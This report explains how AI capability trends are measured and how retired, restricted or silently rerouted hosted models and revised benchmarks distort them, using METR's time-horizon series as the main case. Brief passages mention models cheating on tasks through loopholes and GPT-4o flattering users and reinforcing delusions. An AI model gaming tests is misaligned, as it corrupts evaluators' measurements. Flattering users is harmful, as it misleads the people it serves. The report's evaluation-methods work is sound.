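# Retired and restricted AI models and the measurement of capability trends

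## How capability trends are measured and where gaps come from

A capability trend is an estimate of how fast AI models have improved at some kind of work over a period, usually several years. Evaluators estimate it by giving the same test to models from different points in the period and comparing the results. However, they can give a new test only to models they can access. Developers have shut down many of their older models, limit some of the newest to selected testers, and never release others. An evaluator who wants to measure progress since 2022 may therefore have a good new test but no models from 2022 to run it on, and many results from 2022 on tests that no longer distinguish between strong models.

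### Terms

A model version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Developers usually sell a version under a dated name. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 as gpt-4-0314 in March 2023 and as gpt-4-0613 in June. The choice of version can affect a measured trend. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index, and gives the March version 126.0 and the June version 121.8, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

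Outsiders can use a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or a cloud company, whereas anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model. A retired model is a hosted model that no longer answers requests. A restricted model is available only to its developer or to selected users or testers. In practice, many researchers also use open-weight models through a hosting company, and so depend on that company. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured eight open-weight variants through one commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. The weights still exist, but nobody can repeat the study as specified.

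A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The harness is the software around the model during the test: prompts, tools, scoring code, and limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The frontier on a given date is the best result any model had achieved by then. Coverage is the share of model-and-benchmark pairs in a study that have a comparable result.

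### Fitting a trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains one of the longest series. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran each model about eight times on each task. For each model they then fitted a curve:

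probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

The trend comes from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of each model's time horizon plotted against its release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, the time in which such a measure doubles. Kwa and colleagues found 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For just two models the arithmetic is:

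doubling time = days elapsed / log₂(growth factor)

In a hypothetical example, an older model has a time horizon of 10 minutes, and a newer one, released 480 days later, has a time horizon of 80 minutes. The growth factor is 8, log₂ of 8 is 3, and the doubling time is 480 / 3 = 160 days. If the evaluator then repairs some faulty tasks and runs both models again, the older model's time horizon might fall to 5 minutes while the newer one's stays at 80. The growth factor would become 16, its base-2 logarithm 4, and the doubling time 120 days. Progress would appear a third faster only because the older model's result changed. If the evaluator could no longer run the older model, they could not learn which of the two doubling times is right for the repaired tasks.

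Percentage scores need different treatment because they stop at 100 and cannot keep doubling. One remedy is to stretch the scale near its ends. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score Y, written as a fraction, with ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which grows without limit as Y approaches 1. Another is to combine many benchmarks into one capability scale and fit the line to that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and reports that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

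Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any single model's time horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so an unusually easy sample of tasks raises all the models' time horizons together and changes the slope little. This reasoning assumes that all the models attempted the same tasks, and gaps in the record undermine that assumption.

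### The table of models against benchmarks

A trend study starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table below is invented, but every cause it gives for a gap is common.

| Model | Benchmark 1 (2023) | Benchmark 2 (2024) | Benchmark 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (hosted, 2023) | 64% | 21% | *empty: model retired in 2025* |
| Model B (open-weight, 2024) | 80% | *empty: test never run* | 7% |
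| Model C (hosted, 2025) | 96% | 63% | 35% |
| Model D (restricted, 2026) | 97% | *empty: result not published* | *empty: model restricted* |

Eight of the twelve cells hold a result, so coverage is 67%. Who could fill the empty cells depends on the model. Anyone with enough hardware could run Model B on Benchmark 2 now. Model D's developer could publish the figure it has, or let an outsider run Benchmark 3. Model A can be tested only if its developer kept the weights and starts the model up again.

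Retirement affected METR's series from the beginning. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available from OpenAI when Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, so they tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead. They plotted these substitutes at the originals' release dates, so the early part of the trend depends partly on OpenAI's claim that the substitutes perform equivalently. METR's revision of the series, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Retirement also prevents researchers from rerunning a model to find out why a test failed. One model in Sarkar's study, deepseek-v3.1:671b, returned no usable answer in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar suspects that the test software timed out too soon, but the model is no longer available and the cause has not been established.

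Restricted models can appear in a dataset without a score. Epoch AI's data, for example, include an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026. The entry is labeled "Unreleased" and has no index value.

Many other results are missing because nobody ran the test. METR runs every task six times, has people check suspicious runs for cheating, and needs at least one to two weeks per model. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against treating the results as a complete record of the most capable models. As of its May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Whole groups of models can also go untested on a benchmark. Almost all the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were closed, so Gundlach and colleagues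 could not estimate a trend for open-weight models there. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and elsewhere, covers science and mathematics back to early 2024 but coding and cybersecurity only back to late 2025, because earlier models had too few results on those tests.

Outsiders can't tell an unpublished result from a test that nobody ran. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. METR says a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it, so someone may have a result for months before the public sees it.

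Real tables are far emptier than the invented one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about 19% of the 6,802 cells, even after dropping every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Counting only strictly comparable scores would lower that share further, because some came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Low coverage would do limited harm if the empty cells fell at random, but retirement makes old models unavailable for testing, and restriction does the same to new ones.

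### Why an old score often cannot fill a gap

Looking up what an old model scored when it was new often does not help, even when such a score exists.

The most common reason is saturation, which happens when several strong models score near the top of a benchmark and it no longer separates them. In the table above, Models C and D are one point apart on Benchmark 1, so we can't tell whether D is slightly or vastly better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites work by Akhtar and colleagues, who found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Benchmarks can also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026)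 notes a milder case, in which the models of 2023 all score low on an index built from today's hard tests and their order is mostly noise. So even if an old model still runs, testing it on a new benchmark may not produce useful information.

METR has had difficulty measuring both the weakest and the strongest models. To measure models from before 2023, it wrote 66 very short tasks, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. On the full suite, GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

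Benchmarks also contain mistakes, and people correct them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, that found errors in 6.49% of all questions and in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A corrected benchmark is a new benchmark. If an old model's answers were saved, an evaluator can score them again with a corrected answer key, but if the wording of a question changed, the model has to answer it again. The paper therefore recommends that benchmarks carry version numbers. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, already does this. When a hosted model disappears, its scores stay on the leaderboard, frozen and labelled with the benchmark version used. The label protects readers from a false comparison, but the model has no score on the new version.

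Harnesses also change, sometimes within one series, so an old score and a new one can differ for reasons unrelated to progress. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its agent software (the part of the harness that lets a model take actions step by step) for o1 and o1-preview. When METR later moved to a different harness, GPT-4o's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and a task-by-task comparison showed that the model did significantly better with the old harness.

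Changes in the statistical analysis are easier to deal with, because anyone who has the original runs can redo the calculation, even for retired models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a curve-fitting mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

Finally, gaps appear when evaluators ask questions that nobody had in mind when the old tests ran. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know how much it had cost to run a model on a benchmark. Calculating this requires the number of tokens used and the price per token at the time, which a percentage score does not include. They got the token counts from Epoch AI and the old prices from Internet Archive copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*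 examines whether the way a model solves an easy task reveals how it would do on harder ones. This requires the full text of the model's reasoning, which companies do not consistently provide, even for hosted models that are still running. For reasoning models, the main experiments therefore relied mostly on open-weight ones.

### Three questions that need different models

How much a missing score matters depends on what the evaluator is asking. Measuring how fast the frontier is advancing requires only the strongest models at each date, and METR skipped some weaker ones in its revision because they were unlikely to change the trend. But there are few frontier models, so each one has a large effect on the estimate. Kwa and colleagues had twelve for 2019 to 2025, and they express low confidence in their separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because it is based on only seven models.

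A second question is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. yaroslavvb defines the lag for an open-weight model as the time since any closed model first reached the same score. By that measure GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, with GPT-5.4 the first to reach its score. Measuring the lag on a new test requires running both strong open-weight models and the formerly leading closed models they have caught up with, some of which may have been shut down by then. Epoch AI at first put the average lag at three months and now gives four months for the period since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, with the caution that private tests run through outside hosting companies may understate what open-weight models can do.

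A third trend is the cost of a fixed capability, measured by using an old model's score as the threshold. GPT-4-0314 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored 53% at $0.12. Using the successively cheaper models that met the threshold, Epoch AI estimates that the price of GPT-4's performance on these questions fell 40-fold a year. For other thresholds and benchmarks, its estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate only 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because they count the cost of a whole benchmark run, and newer models use many more tokens per question.

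*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* took a more direct approach, running all the major older models that still answered requests in the summer of 2025 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B matched its performance for about $0.0014. The analysis had to apply 2025 prices to earlier dates. The paper describes this as mostly safe for hosted models, whose prices rarely change after release, but less so for open-weight ones. An estimate of this kind is still possible after the model being matched is retired, provided that someone recorded that model's score, price and token use on the same test while it still ran.

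## How hosted models change and disappear

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a schedule for withdrawing models. Evaluators can use these schedules to see how long a model will remain testable, although the companies use different terms and promise different amounts of notice.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides the life of a Claude model into four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model no longer receives updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After that date the model is retired, and every request to it fails. Anthropic's own API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model) returns a 404 error, the standard code for something that does not exist. OpenAI has three stages: active, deprecated and shutdown.

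Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It recently gave 60 to 62 days' notice for each of Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, compared with about six months for Claude 3 Opus.

OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized variants such as its coding models, and as little as two weeks for previews. The notice can be shorter when safety or compliance concerns require it. But on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their "mini" versions, on January 14, 2027. None of these is a preview, and OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the three months' notice.

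Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists a model's earliest possible shutdown date, and Google announces the exact date later. In June 2026 the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro was October 16, and the model ran until December 1. Preview models can get very little notice. On February 26, 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on March 9, 11 days later. A user replying to Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* pointed out that Google's documentation promised at least two weeks' notice for previews and asked for a delay until March 12, but Google shut the model down on March 9 as planned.

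Cloud companies that resell access to models set their own retirement schedules. Anthropic warns that retirement dates for its models on Amazon Bedrock and in the Google-managed version on Google Cloud can differ from those on its own API. Google's two services can also list different dates for the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a user points out that the Gemini API listed no shutdown date for that model while Google Cloud listed October 20, 2026. An evaluator who finds a model missing from one service should therefore check the others.

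Providers can also restrict access to a model long before they shut it down. In September 2026 Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, but said it had not deprecated them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, only existing users could call gpt-4-0314, the original GPT-4, from January 10, 2024, more than two years before the model shut down. A research group that started work in 2025 could not have tested it, although the schedule still showed it as running.

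### How long models last

The table below gives the lifetimes of 14 models on their developers' own services, counted from public release. The shutdown dates come from the companies' schedules and release notes, except for the latest changes at Google, which come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a republication of Google's announcements. "Scheduled" means the date was still in the future in early December 2026. "Rerouted" means the old name still works but Google sends requests to a different model.

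| Model | Released | Last available | Days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 13, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 56 | rerouted |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 13, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 | 63 | scheduled, to be rerouted |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Nov 18, 2025 | Mar 9, 2026 | 111 | rerouted |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Feb 27, 2025 | Jul 14, 2025 | 137 | shut down |
| o1-preview | Sep 12, 2024 | Jul 28, 2025 | 319 | shut down |
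| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 365 | shut down |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 389 | shut down |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | Jan 22, 2027 | 424 | scheduled |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 427 | shut down |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 491 | scheduled |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 17, 2025 | Dec 1, 2026 | 532 | rerouted |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 604 | scheduled |
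| gpt-4-1106-preview | Nov 6, 2023 | Mar 26, 2026 | 871 | shut down |
| gpt-4-0314 | Mar 14, 2023 | Mar 26, 2026 | 1,108 | shut down |

In August 2026, OpenAI listed gpt-4-1106-preview, the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, both among past shutdowns, on March 26, and among upcoming ones, on October 23. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the model was already gone in March. A later list in the thread assigns the October date to fine-tuned versions, which customers had trained further on their own data. This is a user's reading, not OpenAI's, but it fits OpenAI's plan to remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 on the same day. March 26 is the relevant date for anyone who wanted to test the original model.

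Google retired even generally available models quickly. It began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day it announced the model's deprecation, although it had advertised an introductory price until the end of the year. It gave two weeks' notice before retiring Gemini 4 Argon, which it had called its most capable model in October.

The table does not show whether models now disappear faster than they used to. The 2026 models in it were all available only briefly, but a 2026 model that lasts longer would still be running and so would not be in the table. Anthropic makes planning somewhat easier by giving each active Claude model a date before which it does not expect to retire the model, usually a year after release. For Claude Opus 4.6, that date is February 5, 2027.

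### What a study that starts now can still run

Suppose a research group wants to run a new test in early December 2026 on every major hosted model released since 2023. The oldest general-purpose OpenAI models it could still use are the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and only until January 14. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, o1 and the first version of GPT-4o all had a shutdown date of October 23, and OpenAI no longer lists them among its upcoming shutdowns. Anthropic's oldest available model is Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Google still runs Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2025, but only for customers who had already used the 2.5 models.

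The group would have to test the models in order of their shutdown dates, GPT-5 and o3 first, then GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per model, testing would fit within Anthropic's 60 days' notice, but only barely within the 11 days Google gave for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, by April 2027 its oldest general-purpose GPT model on the API will be GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

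If hosted models stay available for about 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, an evaluator can run a new test only on hosted models released in about the last 14 months. With a doubling time of 4 months, that window contains 14 / 4 = 3.5 doublings, and the evaluator would have to estimate the trend from the few frontier models released in it. For earlier periods, the evaluator needs old scores, open-weight models or statistical estimates.

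Substitutes for old models disappear too. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models in January 2024. METR used davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in their place, but OpenAI scheduled both for shutdown on September 28, 2026.

### Why companies retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Google gave a similar reason for limiting access to the Gemini 2.5 models, saying that this would leave enough capacity for existing users and new applications. A model's weights have to be in the memory of expensive chips before it can answer any requests, and a server is cheapest to run when it handles many requests for the same model at once. An old model with few users therefore occupies chips that could serve far more people with a newer model. Engineers must also keep the old model working as they change the software around it.

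OpenAI has cited declining usage, better reliability and an easier choice for developers as reasons for retiring models. Some customers disagreed, including one user in *Deprecation notice* who objected that removing models people had relied on for years makes a service less reliable.

Legal and reputational risk probably matters too, although the companies say less about it. A developer may be held responsible for what an old model tells its users, even if the model lacks the safety training of its successors. OpenAI and Anthropic both say at the start of their schedules that they retire older models as they release safer and more capable ones, and OpenAI reserves the right to shorten the notice period for safety or compliance reasons. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one commentator's argument that GPT-4o was unsafe because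 it was especially prone to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. OpenAI's schedule does not give this as a reason for withdrawing the version of GPT-4o in question, so it's unclear how much it mattered.

Anthropic acknowledges the cost to research. Among the downsides of retirement it lists that researchers lose access to models "for ongoing and comparative studies."

### When the name stays and the model changes

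An evaluator can also lose a model without seeing an error, because many companies offer aliases, names that point to whichever version the company currently prefers. On January 21, 2026, Google pointed the alias gemini-pro-latest to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and it planned to move the alias to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about six weeks later. An evaluator who ran half of a test under that name in February and the other half in April would have mixed two models in one score.

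The usual advice is to request a dated version instead, but providers can redirect even a dated name to a different model. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on April 4, 2025. It redirected the name to a newer preview on May 6, and to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro by June 26. Google's deprecation table lists the name's shutdown date as December 2, 2025, almost seven months after the original version became unavailable.

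Google has since made redirection a regular way of retiring models. A reply on its forum had told users that requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview would return an error after the shutdown, but Google instead pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Since December 1, 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that this can change answers, speed and cost. A redirected request may be better than a failed one for a business, but it is worse for an evaluator because the test runs normally and produces a score for the wrong model.

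### When the interface changes

A model can also stay the same while the company removes settings on which an earlier test depended. The most important of these is temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of the next token. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

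T is the temperature. At T = 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability, so repeated runs become more alike. Many evaluators have therefore used a temperature of 0. Two related settings, top_p and top_k, restrict the choice to the most likely tokens.

Anthropic removed all three settings in the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. Earlier versions still accept them for older models, but reject any value other than the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. An evaluator can therefore repeat an old protocol on Claude Opus 4.6 by requesting an earlier API version, but can't apply the same protocol to its successors. To keep a series consistent, the evaluator would have to rerun the older models at the default settings while those models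 are still available.

Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026. According to TecAdmin, callers who move from Gemini 2.5 to its replacements also can no longer set an exact budget of reasoning tokens and must choose a general level instead. This makes it harder to compare two models at equal effort. Callers also can no longer write the beginning of the model's answer, a technique that evaluators have used to force answers into a fixed format.

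Companies withdraw testing tools as well. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its Evals platform on November 30. The platform let customers define and run tests. OpenAI also set August 26 as the end date for its Assistants API, so harnesses built on that API would have needed rewriting even if the model they tested was still running.

### Changed behavior and lost capability

The best-known study of changes between versions of a hosted model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written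 fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse Over Time?* (2023) that the study had measured the models' behavior (what they do with a particular prompt) rather than their capability (what they are able to do). All 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100% and always answering "no" would have scored 0%. After also trying composite numbers, they concluded that the models were mostly guessing and that GPT-4's usual guess had switched from "prime" to "not prime." In the programming test, the June version had often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the answer from running as submitted, but the study had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

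Chen and colleagues later repeated the prime test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this mixture, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation well. The March result fits it less well because it is far above 50%. I think their broader point still holds, that a lower score with one prompt and one strict scoring rule doesn't show that a model has lost an ability. An evaluator would need to try other prompts on both versions to find out. Outsiders could no longer do that on OpenAI's API once the company had shut down the March version and then, as scheduled for October 2026, the June one.

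### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

An evaluator who suspects a silent change can compare samples of a model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a method for this in *Model Equality Testing*. A model's answers vary from run to run, so two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that the model has changed. The method therefore tests whether two collections of answers could plausibly have come from the same probability distribution.

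The tester first picks a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from a trusted reference, for example by running the downloaded weights of an open-weight model. They then collect answers to the same prompts from the hosted service, using the same settings, and calculate a distance between the two collections called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

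Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the service, E is an average over pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. For k, Gao and colleagues recommend counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To decide whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester calculates the distances between pairs of samples from a single model. If the observed distance exceeds 95% of those values, the tester concludes that the service is running something different from the reference.

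With an average of only 10 answers per prompt, the method usually detected changes such as compressed weights or additional training (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which services offer models) that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. The test shows that a difference exists, but not whether the service's answers are worse.

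Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they can only check whether the model has changed by comparing its current answers with answers saved earlier. They also need a record of the settings used for the earlier answers, since a change in temperature would look like a change in the model.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests that examine only a model's text output struggle when a company compresses the model slightly or sends only some requests to a cheaper one. Log probabilities, which record the likelihood a model assigns to each token, give stronger evidence, but many services don't provide them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and compare its average log probability over time. They report that this can detect a change as small as one step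 of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

### Open-weight models and their hosts

A developer can't retire an open-weight model in the same way, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) recommends that businesses that want to avoid forced migrations run such models on their own servers. But the largest models need several expensive chips, and researchers who instead rent access from a hosting company can still lose access to a model, as happened in Sarkar's study.

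Two hosts can also run the same weights differently. Many quantize the weights, storing them with fewer digits to save memory, which can slightly change the answers. Hosts also differ in how they format a conversation before passing it to the model, how long an answer they allow, and what bugs their software has. Gao and colleagues' 11 deviating endpoints show that such differences are common enough to matter. An evaluator who compares an open-weight model on one host in 2024 with the same model on another in 2026 might find a change even though the weights are identical. Running the downloaded weights directly removes the host as a cause, but the evaluator still has to keep the precision, conversation format and other settings the same.

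## What happens when a test is revised and old models cannot be run again

In January 2026, METR replaced Time Horizon 1, the first version of its time-horizon measurements, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR changed the tasks and the harness at the same time and re-estimated fewer than half of the models. It published the old and new values side by side, so we can calculate what the trend would have looked like if some older models had already been unavailable.

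### What METR changed

METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, changing each task's definition, the estimate of how long a person needs to complete it, or both. All the added tasks came from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the first version. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work.

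METR particularly needed more long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, frontier models' time horizons were rising through the range of one to four hours in 2025, and the first suite had 14 tasks in that range. With so few tasks, changing a handful can noticeably move a model's time horizon. The new suite increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

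METR also moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built itself in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a Time Horizon 1 value. It gives three reasons for leaving out the rest. Some were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The remainder were so far behind the frontier at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

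METR has new values for GPT-4-32k-0314 (a variant of the original GPT-4 that accepts longer inputs) and o1-preview only because it tested them on the new tasks before OpenAI shut them down. METR was still using Vivaria at the time, so these values combine the new tasks with the old harness.

### How the trend moved

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (confidence interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Time horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 165 days, and about 6.9-fold with one of 131 days.

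The table below shows the seven models for which METR's comparison lists both values.

| Model | Time Horizon 1 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

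The trend became steeper because estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newer ones rose. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and random variation between runs.

A statistical analysis of the new suite may explain why GPT-4's values moved so far. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a person. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. In the flat range, a slight change in a model's performance on the tasks can move its time horizon by many minutes. Both versions of GPT-4 are in that range, so even a modest change in the tasks could have moved their values a lot.

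METR warns against dismissing the difference as noise, even though the new doubling time since 2023 (131 days) is just inside the confidence interval of the old one (165 days). The interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks and should agree more closely than that. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different trend. On that view, the two estimates measure slightly different quantities. The two fits also use somewhat different sets of models, which could account for part of the gap.

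### The stitched series

METR did not re-estimate any model from before 2023. To calculate a doubling time for the whole period, it built what it calls a stitched trend, which combines the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before.

This result can't show whether the early trend would also have changed on the new suite, because the first three points have the same values in both versions. Those points strongly influence the trend line because they are years earlier than most of the others. If METR had re-run those three models and their time horizons had fallen, as GPT-4's did, the line would have become steeper and the doubling time shorter. Higher time horizons would have had the opposite effect.

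Stitching can also create a bend in the trend. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a time horizon of about 2 seconds on the old suite. The doubling time between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is about 203 days using GPT-4's old value of 5.4 minutes, but about 222 days using GPT-4's new value of 3.5 minutes with GPT-2's old value. This makes progress appear slower before 2023 and faster afterward, although there is no new data on GPT-2. If GPT-2's value had also fallen by 35%, the doubling time would still be 203 days. Stitching may partly explain why, as METR notes, the stitched trend fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one did.

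Rerunning GPT-2 might not have changed its value much, because that value depends mostly on the very short tasks that METR wrote for weak models, and none of the 73 added tasks came from that set. If the value would have stayed about the same, the bend is a real feature of the new suite. Someone could still check this by adapting the harness, because OpenAI published GPT-2's weights. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are harder to check, because OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of even the models METR used in their place.

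An earlier version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), partly avoided this dependence on the earliest models. It found that growth from 2023 to 2025, measured without the very short tasks, was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, which made it reasonable to describe the series with one doubling time. The doubling time is now 131 days since 2023 and 196 days overall, so a single number no longer describes the series well.

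### What GPT-4's old value would have hidden

GPT-4-0314 came out 986 days before Claude Opus 4.5. If METR had not been able to run it on the new tasks, it could have done what it did with GPT-3 and kept the old value. Joining values from two versions of a test in this way is called splicing. The effect on the doubling time between these two models is easy to calculate:

| Values used | GPT-4-0314 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Growth factor | Doublings | Doubling time |
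|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 5.4 min | 289 min | 53.5 | 5.74 | 172 days |
| Both new | 3.5 min | 320 min | 91.4 | 6.51 | 151 days |
| Spliced | 5.4 min | 320 min | 59.3 | 5.89 | 167 days |

The full revision shortens the doubling time by about 20 days, and the spliced version by only about 4. If METR had not re-run GPT-4, it would have missed most of the revision's effect. An evaluator who saw the doubling time fall from 172 days to 167 might reasonably have concluded that the new tasks made almost no difference.

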